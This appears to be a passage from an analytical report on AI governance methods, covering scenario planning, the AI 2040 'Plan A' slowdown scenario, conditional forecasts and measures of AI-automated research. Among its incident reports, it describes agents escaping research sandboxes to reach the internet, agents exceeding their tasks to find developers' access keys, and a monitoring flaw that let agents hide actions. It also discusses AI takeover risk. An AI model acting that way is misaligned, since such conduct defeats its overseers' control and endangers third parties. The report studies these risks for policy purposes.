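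Bengio and colleagues also use scenarios, drawing on research by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Their scenarios for 2030 cover a similarly wide range, from a slowdown in AI progress to a dramatic acceleration.

### From scenarios to a list of things a government must be able to do

Officials need more than a scenario to decide what to buy or whom to hire. Capability-based planning, which defence and emergency planners already use, adds the step of identifying what a government would have to be able to do in each scenario. Mengesha and colleagues tried it on AI in an August 2026 pilot.

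They considered four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, AI-assisted biological attacks, AI-assisted cyberattacks, and the use of AI to seize power. Within each kind, they varied three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and looked for a scenario for each of the eight combinations. They then listed 65 government capabilities, each an action on a target, such as containing a model that is already in use. For every scenario, a rater decides whether a capability applies, whether the government could use it in time, and whether anything could replace it. The rater then scores its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3.

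A government can apply different decision rules to these ratings. For example, a "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability helps without serious side effects, while a "decisive" rule counts only those in which it stops the crisis. Most of the rules produced nearly the same ranking of capabilities, with getting the responsible institutions to act and acting jointly with other countries at or near the top. If that result holds up, a government could begin work on those two capabilities before it has settled on a rule or a forecast.

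There are good reasons to wait for better data. Mengesha and colleagues did the rating themselves and covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each rated at most twice. They call the results preliminary and attach little weight to the exact ranking.

The rules also agree partly because of how they are defined. Four of the five require only that a capability be at least moderately effective. The "decisive" rule requires the highest score, and its ranking is very different. Containing a model in use meets it in 32% of scenarios, more than any other capability, while mobilising institutions meets it in only 4%. All five rules count scenarios without measuring how much a capability achieves in each, which favours measures that help a little in many crises. The invented table above includes the size of the benefit and produces three different winners.

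### How robust planning can go wrong

A measure that works in every future may be too weak in the one that matters most. In the invented example, testing has value in every future, but if progress is fast it achieves only about a fifth of what licences would. The same danger appears in the pilot's loss-of-control scenarios, where up to 12 of the 13 rated capabilities were indispensable. A government that had half of them might fail as badly as one that had none. The capabilities needed only in the most extreme scenarios were all ways to contain AI's computing power, its models, their use or the infrastructure around them. A government could acquire these separately as insurance, which is more promising than hoping that a generally useful measure will also cover the worst case.

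Scenario sets can also be biased. American emergency planners derived a national list of capabilities from 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues report that this skewed the list towards terrorism and away from other threats. Counting the scenarios equally gave terrorism 80% of the weight, although nobody had claimed that 80% of future disasters would be terrorist attacks. Planners who leave out probabilities therefore still make a guess about them, but it is implicit in their choice of scenarios rather than stated openly.

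Mengesha and colleagues try to limit this by choosing the dimensions first and then looking for a scenario for every combination. But they acknowledge that when several scenarios fitted one combination, they chose the more severe, and that their collection matches Britain's Take-Off world better than Slow Burn. An official could check how much this affects the ranking by recalculating it with the severe scenarios at half weight.

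The most common failure is that officials hold the exercise and then carry on as before. The Government Office for Science says departments have used its first set of scenarios widely to test policies, but its foreword names no policy that changed as a result. The American list is better evidence of influence, because the scenarios shaped, even if badly, what the government thought it needed.

Agreement on a measure doesn't guarantee action either. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, which both camps support. They blame this partly on the number of people who have to cooperate. Resilience requires new laws, money and coordination between agencies, while a president can restrict a few companies with one order. State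 legislators in California, New York and Illinois have done more by passing frontier AI laws, though they could have done so without studying any scenarios.

Governments could find out cheaply whether these workshops are worth holding. Before a workshop, each department would write down what it plans to do and how much it will spend. Six months later, an auditor would compare that plan with what the department did and ask officials why they had or hadn't changed it. If the plans hardly ever changed, either the plans were already robust or officials weren't taking the workshops seriously, and their reasons would help show which.

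## Can a proposal be tested by writing out the future in which it is used?

Britain's scenarios let a department try many policies against the same five futures. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, instead starts from a single proposal in a test it calls "scenario scrutiny" (*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, a post from October 2025). The proposal's author writes a plausible series of events, preferably with dates, in which the proposal makes the world better. After each event, the author asks what happens next, and whether any government or company could do better for itself by acting differently. If the story reaches its good ending only through a step that nobody can explain, the proposal has a gap at that step.

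### What the writing exposes

Most of the post consists of examples. One is a call for democratic, multinational development of AGI. Hardly anyone objects to that, but an author who has to describe how it would work in practice may find that the proposal contained no plan. Another is retraining people who lose their jobs to AI. An author who expects them to move to manual jobs, or to jobs where customers want a human, has to say how many such jobs there are and how soon automated researchers will solve robotics, so that robots can do the manual ones too.

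Some American strategies amount to building AGI before China does. The post quotes the writer Gwern, who asks what the United States would do with a lead of, say, a year. It could sabotage Chinese projects, sell China a licence, or simply enjoy the economic growth until China catches up. Someone who hasn't chosen among these doesn't yet know what they want the lead for. People who propose an international safety agreement may forget that countries which were racing before they signed will probably look for ways out of it.

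The group found a fault in its own plan by writing out the scenario. It wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had a "superhuman coder", then noticed that a robust agreement would need verification technology, much of which didn't exist. So it added a crash programme for that technology earlier in the story and changed what it wanted governments to do now. This is the post's best evidence for the method, because someone arguing for a pause in general terms could easily have missed the problem.

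The remaining example is a law that makes AI developers liable for harm. The group tests it in the scenario of *AI 2027*, where the leading American company has an AI that speeds up its research 50-fold but may have the wrong aims. A Chinese competitor is two months behind. The company can carry on and risk losing control of the AI, or stop and lose its lead, and the threat of lawsuits does little to change that choice.

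Liability would do better in a scenario where the main danger is criminals misusing AI, because the courts would still be there afterwards to make the company pay, which gives it a reason to take care. The group accepts this, and says the test works best on "grand plans". For a more modest measure, it suggests writing a scenario in which the measure matters, then asking how likely that scenario is and how much the author had to contrive events to reach it. The result is a conditional forecast, which other people can dispute.

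A commenter objects to the assumption that governments follow their interests, citing President Trump's tariffs and export policies. The method allows for such a leader, since the group only asks writers to give a reason when somebody acts against their own interests. But a story about an impulsive president could go in so many directions that writing one of them does little to test a proposal.

### Plan A

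In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published its own plan in story form, *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Thomas Larsen and five co-authors. In the story, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field, from 2030 to 2040. The group calls Plan A a recommendation rather than a prediction, but considers it plausible enough to aim for.

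The table follows the year-by-year account in *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide for business readers written with the help of AI. The right-hand column lists the main conditions that must hold for each stage to work.

| Period | What happens in the story | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | Congress passes a transparency law that changes little, and AI dominates the presidential election | AI alarms voters before any company has fully automated AI research |
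| 2029 | The United States proposes a deal, China accepts, and all new training pauses | A president prefers ending the race to winning it, and inspectors can find nearly all AI chips |
| 2030–2035 | Training resumes in the open, up to the level of top human experts | Governments can control the pace, and keep admitting each other's inspectors |
| 2035–2040 | Capabilities stay at that level while AI systems work on alignment | People can control expert-level AI and get honest research out of it |
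| 2040 | People hand more institutions over to AI, and the move to superintelligence begins | Researchers have good evidence that the AI is trustworthy |

The story doesn't require the two governments to trust each other. Companies that bought chips equivalent to more than 10,000 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $100 million, declare them first. Within a year, the governments have accounted for every company that holds more than 0.001% of the world's AI compute. They can't trace the chips from about 1% of sales. They find half of these chips through satellite images of data centres, and offer cash and amnesty for the rest. Meanwhile, inspectors fit data centres with devices that show whether anyone is training a new model.

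Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready. He also reports that the group calculated that a secret project using hidden chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, put the cost of the initial hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars.

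Once training resumes, companies have to publish nearly all their research. Kokotajlo told Axios that they should be open about everything except the weights, so that outsiders can check their work. The openness would also help other companies and countries catch up, which the group wants because it fears a few firms or leaders controlling all the strongest AI.

The plan also tries to make progress reversible. Regulators steer developers towards bigger training runs and away from better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but nobody can recall an algorithm once it has spread. China builds its new data centres in Canada, and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, the Americans and Canadians would move to seize the Chinese centres, but China would destroy the centres first. The reverse would happen in Mongolia, so neither side could race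 ahead with the chips it had accumulated under the deal.

China's reasons for agreeing are fairly convincing. Its leaders have their own fears about unemployment and uncontrollable AI, and Alexander adds that a country losing a race gains from an enforced tie. The American president's reasons are much less clear.

### The alternatives and their odds

The scenario compares Plan A with other choices a president might make in 2029. Eli Lifland estimated how each would turn out if tried, and five of the authors estimated how likely each is to happen. Hamamoto reports both sets of figures.

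| Plan | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage Chinese AI and use the lead for safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company slows down by itself | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

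Lifland is confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C and D, but not in the exact numbers. In 2025 Greenblatt, one of the six authors, used similar labels and put the risk of takeover at 7% under his version of Plan A, whereas Lifland's figure implies 28%. Rodriguez and Cox put the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at 5–20%.

The table omits Plan S, an indefinite halt. In a discussion of the launch, the AI Futures Project called it a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". The group prefers Plan A because it expects a halt to collapse within a decade or so, with less safety research done by then.

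Plan A can be worth working for even if it is unlikely to happen. On Lifland's figures, a campaign that raised its chance by five percentage points, taken entirely from Plan D, would cut the risk of takeover by about 2.4 points. Moving the same five points from Plan D to domestic regulation would cut the risk by only one point. Domestic regulation is therefore the better goal for a campaigner if it is more than about 2.4 times as easy to bring about. Kokotajlo has since moved toward domestic regulation. Rodriguez and Cox report that he now wants the United States to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, partly because Chinese progress relies so much on American progress.

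The timetable is already out of date. In the scenario's account of an unrestrained race, the superhuman AI researcher arrives in mid-2030, after the deal. The group's November forecast puts that milestone in 2027, so a deal in 2029 would be about two years late. Even if engineers began work on the monitoring technology at once, it would be ready in late 2027 at the earliest. Larsen and his co-authors would have to move the deal forward and accept cruder verification. Because the plan has dates, any reader can see that it conflicts with the new forecast. Most governance proposals don't allow this kind of check.

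### Is the optimism selective?

A columnist at Semafor wrote that the plan reads a bit like a fairy tale in which the world's leaders suddenly set aside politics, self-interest and greed. Kokotajlo answered that the aim was careful analysis rather than persuasion, and that others might build something more compelling on it. His answer describes his aims fairly but doesn't explain why the leaders would set those things aside.

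Alexander is more open about this. He says America makes only good choices because the authors decided that it would, while everyone else acts in their own interest and tries to thwart America when that benefits them. By the group's own standard, a story is flawed if an important actor ignores its incentives for no stated reason. The obvious defence is that testing a recommendation to the American government requires supposing that the government follows it.

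That defence works for the decision in 2029, but the deal has to last until 2040, through presidential elections in 2032 and 2036. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that the threat to destroy data centres keeps the peace only while both countries firmly believe that a rapid advance to superintelligence is too dangerous. Presidents change, and public support for a pause may fade. The United States could also copy its models and algorithms elsewhere before China destroyed its data centres. This seems to me the weakest part of the plan.

 

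Domestic politics could also disrupt the plan earlier. A reader commenting on the announcement asks why the government in the story never takes over the AI companies, even though it has the legal powers to do so and voters distrust the firms. Scenario scrutiny should catch a step like this, because a president who followed political incentives might well take it.

Critics also complain that the scenario mixes prediction with aspiration, an objection Mowshowitz lists in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. For example, Alexander writes that superintelligence follows soon after the handover in 2040 mainly for the sake of the narrative, and that if the AI systems wanted until 2100 to be sure of safety, people should give them until 2100. A reader who knows only the title, which includes the year, would think 2040 was the recommended date. Mowshowitz tells those who call the plan too unlikely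 to get to work on an alternative.

Another objection is that if researchers publish everything, somebody may discover an algorithm so efficient that dangerous AI runs on hardware too modest for inspectors to find. One participant in the launch discussion therefore wanted penalties for spreading such knowledge. Kokotajlo replied that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to it if there were political will for it. In another discussion of the plan, someone replied that sudden leaps in design that work with little compute have been rare. Forecasters could help by estimating how fast the compute needed for a given ability will fall, since that rate limits how long any deal based on counting chips can last.

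Some people would object to the plan even if it worked. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan would fail to achieve its authors' goals and would destroy things the critic values. A reply defending the plan concedes that the two governments could start with Plan A and slide into a more authoritarian version, but says the same is true of the other plans. It adds that Plan A would still work tolerably without its ban on open weights and with more privacy for users.

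Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute doubts that an economy could grow by 50% in one year, as the story's does in 2032. The authors say they are unsure of their economic figures. But the growth pays for a large dividend to every citizen, so if it were much slower, voters who had lost their jobs might have less reason to put up with the arrangement.

### Starting from the ending

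One can also choose an end state and work out what would have to be in place before it. Barnett and Scher (2025) do roughly this in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligence built soon to cause human extinction by default. For each of four broad futures, they ask what its preconditions are, what makes it difficult, and what a successful ending would look like. They arrive at about 400 research questions.

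Their preferred future is a worldwide halt to frontier development. Before governments can order a halt, they need the means to enforce one, which Barnett and Scher call an "off switch". To enforce a halt through chips, governments have to know which chips to monitor. That depends on how much compute a dangerous model takes and on a forecast of how that amount will change.

The same reasoning can show that a future is harder to sustain than it looks. In one of the four futures, countries keep AI development slow by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. For this to work, each project needs security strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough that a rival state can monitor and sabotage it. It isn't obvious that such a level exists, or that projects would stay at it as their defences improve.

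In the other two futures, the American government builds advanced AI in a national project, or companies continue with little regulation. Barnett and Scher rate the halt as low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war, and each alternative as high-risk for at least one of these. The ratings are their own judgement, and they concede that a halt is difficult to implement and not a complete strategy. Working backwards gives a thorough list of what a plan needs, but without dates it can't show that something on the list will arrive too late. The AI Futures Project's story did show this for verification.

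### Letting other people play the rivals

An author who writes every side's moves will tend to give opponents moves the plan can handle. In a role-play, other people choose those moves and may want to win. The AI Futures Project runs such an exercise itself and values it because each participant follows the incentives of an assigned role.

In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) surveys ways of thinking about the future of AI and concludes that none can predict it reliably. For example, novelists have to entertain, and experts see the problem through their own discipline. He thinks the most promising tools may be workshops, scenarios and role-plays, if they are realistic and draw on data. That conclusion led to *Intelligence Rising*, a strategy game first developed in 2018, in which participants explore possible AI futures.

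The game has limited value as evidence. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws its lessons from a structured elicitation with the game's three senior facilitators, so those lessons depend on what three people noticed and remembered. The designers also meant the game to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so a disaster in the game is weaker evidence that a disaster is likely in reality.

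More games would be of limited help in estimating how often an agreement would fail. Suppose an agreement broke down in 8 out of 10 games. Even if those games were a random sample of possible futures, the true failure rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 44% to 97%. But they aren't a random sample, because they share the same rules. If those rules make cheating easy, agreements will keep failing however many groups play. A single game can still reveal a move that the proposal's author had overlooked.

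### Ten likely steps make an unlikely story

Each event an author adds to a story makes the whole story less probable. If p₁ is the chance of the first event, and each later p is the chance of an event given that the earlier ones happened, then

P(whole story) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

If a scenario has ten steps, each 90% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has about a 35% chance of happening (0.9¹⁰). Adding detail may still make it seem more likely to readers, because detail makes events easier to imagine. The AI Futures Project warns that this "simulation heuristic", people's tendency to rate easily imagined events as more likely, can mislead authors too.

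Plan A shows that a readable story can be improbable. It puts the chance that the plan happens at 3–15%, and Lifland puts the chance of a great future at 42%. Multiplying these gives a chance of about 1% to 6% that both happen. The chance that events follow the written version, with its particular years and dividends, is much smaller.

But a plan can succeed without following its story. If each of the ten steps had a fallback that worked half the time it was needed, each step would succeed 95% of the time and the whole chain about 60% of the time. An author can use the story to find the steps that have no fallback. In Plan A, one step to check is the agreement between Washington and Beijing. Domestic regulation is a partial fallback for it, since regulation would slow American companies even if China refused.

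Failing in a single story is also a poor reason to reject a proposal. Liability does little in the race that *AI 2027* describes, but it may do a lot against careless companies if AI develops more slowly. Passing the test proves little as well, because a determined author can usually find some way to make the story end well. The AI Futures Project compares the test to asking builders for a blueprint before awarding a contract. A builder who can't produce one probably shouldn't get the contract, though a good blueprint isn't enough to win it.

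The test would be harder to pass if the author wrote only the moves of whoever the proposal advises, and someone who expects the proposal to fail wrote everyone else's. For a plan addressed to the president elected in 2028, the sceptic would write China's response, the companies' lobbying, and the decisions of the presidents elected in 2032 and 2036.

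## What happens to a forecast when people act on it?

In Plan A, the AI Futures Project could choose what the American government does. Forecasters can't choose this, but they still have to assume something about it, because a pause or a strict law would delay the capability they are forecasting. *AI 2027* deals with this by giving two endings that start from roughly the same premises. In one, people slow AI development, and in the other they race.

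### Two forecasts that sound the same

A forecaster who gives AI an even chance of replacing human researchers by 2028 may have allowed for everything, including the chance that governments step in, or may be assuming that nobody slows down. The first kind of forecast is an average over the cases with and without a slowdown, like the cyberattack forecast discussed earlier.

In a made-up example, the chance of arrival by 2028 is 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and a slowdown is 30% likely. The overall chance is then 45%.

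A hospital deciding how quickly to replace its old software needs the 45%, because it can't control whether governments intervene. A government deciding whether to impose a slowdown needs the 60% and the 10%, because the difference between them is the effect of the slowdown. A minister who mistook the 45% for the risk of doing nothing would think the slowdown reduces the risk by 35 points, when it actually reduces it by 50. The minister might also find 45% reassuring and drop the plan, which would raise the risk to 60%, because the forecast was that low only because the forecaster expected somebody to act.

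The opposite mistake is to treat the 60% as a prediction of what will happen. Someone who does this may decide that a slowdown is hopeless, even though the forecaster only assumed there wouldn't be one.

Until August 2026, readers couldn't tell whether the AI Futures Project's forecasts allowed for political delays. In an appendix to its August update, the project admits that its supplementary materials had implied they did, although the forecasters hadn't thought much about such delays and some had explicitly assumed there would be none. The project now forecasts what happens if development goes "as fast as is technically feasible". The November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 likewise assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown.

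These dates therefore aren't directly comparable with those on Metaculus, where forecasters are asked when AGI will arrive and have to account for politics. Some of the gap between the two sets of dates may come from that difference rather than from different views about AI.

The August and November conditions also differ slightly. OpenAI stopped training its strongest models for 11 days in September, so development was already slower than technically feasible, but few people would call 11 days at one company a substantial slowdown. If a three-month pause followed and no superhuman researcher appeared in 2027, the group could say its condition hadn't been met, and critics that it had been wrong. The group could prevent that argument by stating now how long a pause would void the forecast.

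The group thinks a forecast that leaves out politics is more informative than one that guesses how much governments will do, and its record supports this. It estimates that AI has progressed at roughly 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. Its largest error was about how prominent AI would become in public opinion, though the group suspects it chose a poor survey question to measure this. In the scenario, the Chinese government also consolidates the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened. Both errors are about how people respond to AI. The group graded itself, but it had no obvious reason to invent them.

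To make the comparison, a government also needs a forecast that assumes a slowdown. The August version of the group's model is a step towards one. It explicitly simulates the training of the leading AI model, so the forecasters can estimate what happens if a policy reduces the compute available for development. The method would be of little use for a law on audits or whistleblowers, because such a law's effect on the speed of research is much harder to quantify.

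### Forecasts that change the outcome

Publishing a forecast can affect the outcome even if no government adopts a policy because of it. The best-known example that Sarma and colleagues give is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It began as a description of past progress. The American semiconductor industry then used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, and companies, investors and governments planned their research around the expected dates. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up that pace.

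Sarma and colleagues expect forecasts about AI to work in a similar way. Predictions of early dates attract money and talent, which may bring AI sooner, while predictions of late dates may discourage investment or make people complacent. This is plausible, but they don't measure the effect for AI. Chip companies also had a detailed roadmap to follow, whereas a forecast like "AGI by 2030" doesn't explain how to build AGI.

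Information about how to go faster might have a stronger effect, and Anthropic has acted on that concern. When METR published its investigation of the company in November, Anthropic removed much of the evidence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, that showing exactly what was driving the speed-up would risk giving others a roadmap. He also said the information was commercially sensitive.

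A shared date can also be useful, because safety researchers and regulators can plan around it just as chip companies did. But forecasters and AI companies belong to the same social networks, so they may all make the same mistake, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

A warning can also prevent what it predicts. Suppose experts warn of a 60% chance of a serious accident within a year, and the government takes precautions that, in the experts' view, cut it to 10%. Sceptics had put the chance at 5% with or without precautions. If the year then passes without an accident, this hardly favours either side, because the experts expected it with 90% probability and the sceptics with 95%. Without the precautions, the experts would have given it only a 40% chance, so the same result would have been more than twice as likely on the sceptics' view. People who forget about the precautions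 will therefore count the result too heavily against the experts.

This also protects people whose warnings were wrong, since they can always say the precautions worked. What people discover while taking precautions may be better evidence. During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the agents found unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. They did not find an easy route that would also have hidden their activity from OpenAI's monitors. People can learn from such a test that part of the danger was real without waiting for an accident.

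### Slowing down because AI research is speeding up

Several proposals from late 2026 are explicitly based on a forecast that AI will soon do much of AI research. Each generation of AI would then speed up the research that produces the next. In the full version of this process, called recursive self-improvement, an AI system develops its own successor without human help.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry" and wanted developers to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. He proposed that companies host outside evaluators and coordinate their pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to hosting the evaluators without waiting for the others.

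The argument depends on AI speeding up capabilities research more than it speeds up safety research. If it helped both equally, safety measures wouldn't fall further behind, although everyone would still have less time to react. There is some reason to expect an imbalance, because AI tends to improve fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and it is hard to check whether a model has the aims its developers intended.

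Lifland and colleagues go further in the November post that contains their forecast, arguing that if a superhuman AI researcher is coming in 2027, companies urgently need to pause or at least slow down a lot, because they are not on track to give such a system the right aims. They say a company that then let the system design its own successors would be in an extremely bad position. Their individual estimates of the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work by the end of 2027 range from 35% to 65%.

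Their date comes from several methods. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives a date for a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. Extending employees' estimates of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. The group's full model gives a median of February 2027 when it keeps only the simulated futures that match METR's findings. The median is later if those futures must also match a slower pace in May. The methods agree fairly well, but most use data from inside Anthropic, so they could all be wrong for the same reason.

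Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion that month. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months on the present course, and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

One way to reject these proposals is to doubt the feedback loop. Sarma and colleagues describe a view that AI far beyond human ability could arrive a decade or more after AI research is automated, because ideas become harder to find or hardware and data limit research. METR saw no major obstacle of this kind at Anthropic for the next 12 months. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR changed its understanding of the obstacles several times during the investigation and has no confidence in that conclusion.

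Others reject the slowdown itself. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, disagreed with Amodei's call for one, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported it. Commercial interests don't settle who is right, because companies on both sides have them. A slowdown would reduce Nvidia's chip sales, but the leading developers could gain from one that kept their rivals behind them.

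Someone who accepts the forecast could even conclude that the United States should speed up, since falling behind China would matter more if AI were about to improve itself. Lifland and colleagues have a partial answer. They think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman researcher, and maybe the model itself, so an American company that won the race might not stay ahead for long. Better security would weaken this answer by making theft harder.

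Mowshowitz draws a more cautious lesson from the same forecasts. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than fast progress in 2027 would allow, or if it fails when the decisive events come later. A pause with a fixed end in December 2027 would fail the second test, because the companies could resume just as the danger arrived.

### How much of the research does AI do?

Anyone who wants to slow down when AI takes over AI research needs to know how much of that research AI is doing. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the estimate.

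Sarma and colleagues propose rethinking slow forecasts once the share reaches 50%. Two data points aren't enough to tell when Anthropic would reach that level. If the share kept rising by the same number of percentage points each month, it would reach 50% in about February 2027. If it followed the S-shaped curve common in technology adoption, it would have reached 50% by about October 2026, less than a month after Anthropic published its estimate. The second case supports Sarma and colleagues' view that annual assessments could be too slow.

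The share also doesn't show how fast the research is going. If AI did a fraction a of the work in no time at all, and people did the rest at their old speed, the research would go

1/(1 − a)

times as fast. That gives 1.35 times for 26%, 2 times for 50% and 10 times for 90%. In reality AI takes time and needs supervision, so the true gain from the work it leads is smaller. AI also speeds up work that people lead, which the formula leaves out. Sarma and colleagues add a further complication. As research gets harder, a company may need more automation just to keep up its old pace.

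METR therefore tried to measure the pace directly. It compared how quickly Anthropic's models' scores rose on an index of many benchmarks before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this, and it attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. That would mean AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, the figure Lifland and colleagues use.

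The index may exaggerate the gain because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and the comparison may be unfair because progress between 2023 and 2025 could have been unusually slow. Mowshowitz points out that the results from public models alone could also be explained by a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and little change in the underlying rate. Scores from unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend, but only people with access to the company can see those scores.

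| Measure | Latest result | Whose data or judgement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research that AI leads | 26%, August 2026 | Anthropic and its models | Depends on what counts as leading |
| Employees' estimates of their own productivity | About 12 times, October 2026 | Anthropic's staff, in informal polls | People judge this badly |
| Growth of benchmark scores | 1.9 times the earlier rate | METR, using Anthropic's data | Outsiders can't check most of the evidence |

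The twelvefold estimate and the 1.9 are less contradictory than they look, because a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for experiments to run, and may spend the time saved on less important work. But METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers. An earlier METR trial also gives good reason to doubt such estimates. Sarma and colleagues report that experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are now out of date, but programmers may still misjudge their own speed.

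Anthropic's February 2026 risk report included a survey of staff on how they used its models. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

The companies produce nearly all of this information, and it may soon matter a great deal to them. If reaching 50% triggered a compulsory pause, a company would have a reason to count a project as led by people whenever a person had approved the plan. A company that wants to impress investors has a reason to do the opposite, and Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra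 of METR thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed it already, and McCandlish has promised a report on where Anthropic thinks it stands.

Sarma and colleagues concede that the companies are in the best position to track automation. They suggest a standard measure, which the companies could agree on among themselves or with a government's help, since no company wants to publish awkward numbers alone. On the same day as its November forecast, the AI Futures Project proposed verified disclosures of how companies allocate their compute. Inspectors could probably check how many chips a company uses for research more easily than whether a person or an AI led a project. But these figures would measure only what goes into the research, and tracking how fast the results improve would still require METR's index.

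### What made OpenAI stop?

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. The first pause, in August, lasted two weeks. Профиль's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* reports that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold afterwards. The August pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face, but OpenAI had also just found that it couldn't rule out the Critical rating for Astra.

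The second pause, in September, followed more problems with agents. A research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* adds that agents collecting data from American government websites had gone beyond their tasks and found developers' access keys on the Department of Education's site. Training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI fixed the flaws and cut off internet access.

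Incidents prompted both pauses, and changes in forecasts seem to have played little part. That made the pauses easier to end, because OpenAI could repair a flaw, test the repair and start again. A company that pauses because of a forecast has to decide when alignment is good enough, and there is no agreed test for that. But responding to an incident mainly protects against similar incidents. Better isolation of research environments does little to slow a feedback loop in AI research, and an 11-day pause delays it by about 11 days at most.

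OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, forecasters who wanted to account for the pause had no public confirmation that it had ended. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported flaws found in an earlier review of OpenAI's internal systems. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the repairs.

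The Indian Express presents Amodei's call for a slowdown as a response to the year's hacking incidents, but his argument also relied on the forecast about AI research. It is too early to tell whether the call changed anything at Anthropic. METR's investigation ended on 29 October, less than seven weeks after the essay, and its finding that the pace of progress had doubled is an average over about a year. The same measurement over the following six months would be a better test. If Anthropic were still moving at twice its old pace, the call would have had little visible effect there. If the pace had fallen, forecasters would need to know whether Anthropic had chosen to slow down or had run into an obstacle, because only an obstacle would be a reason to change a forecast that assumes nobody chooses to slow down.
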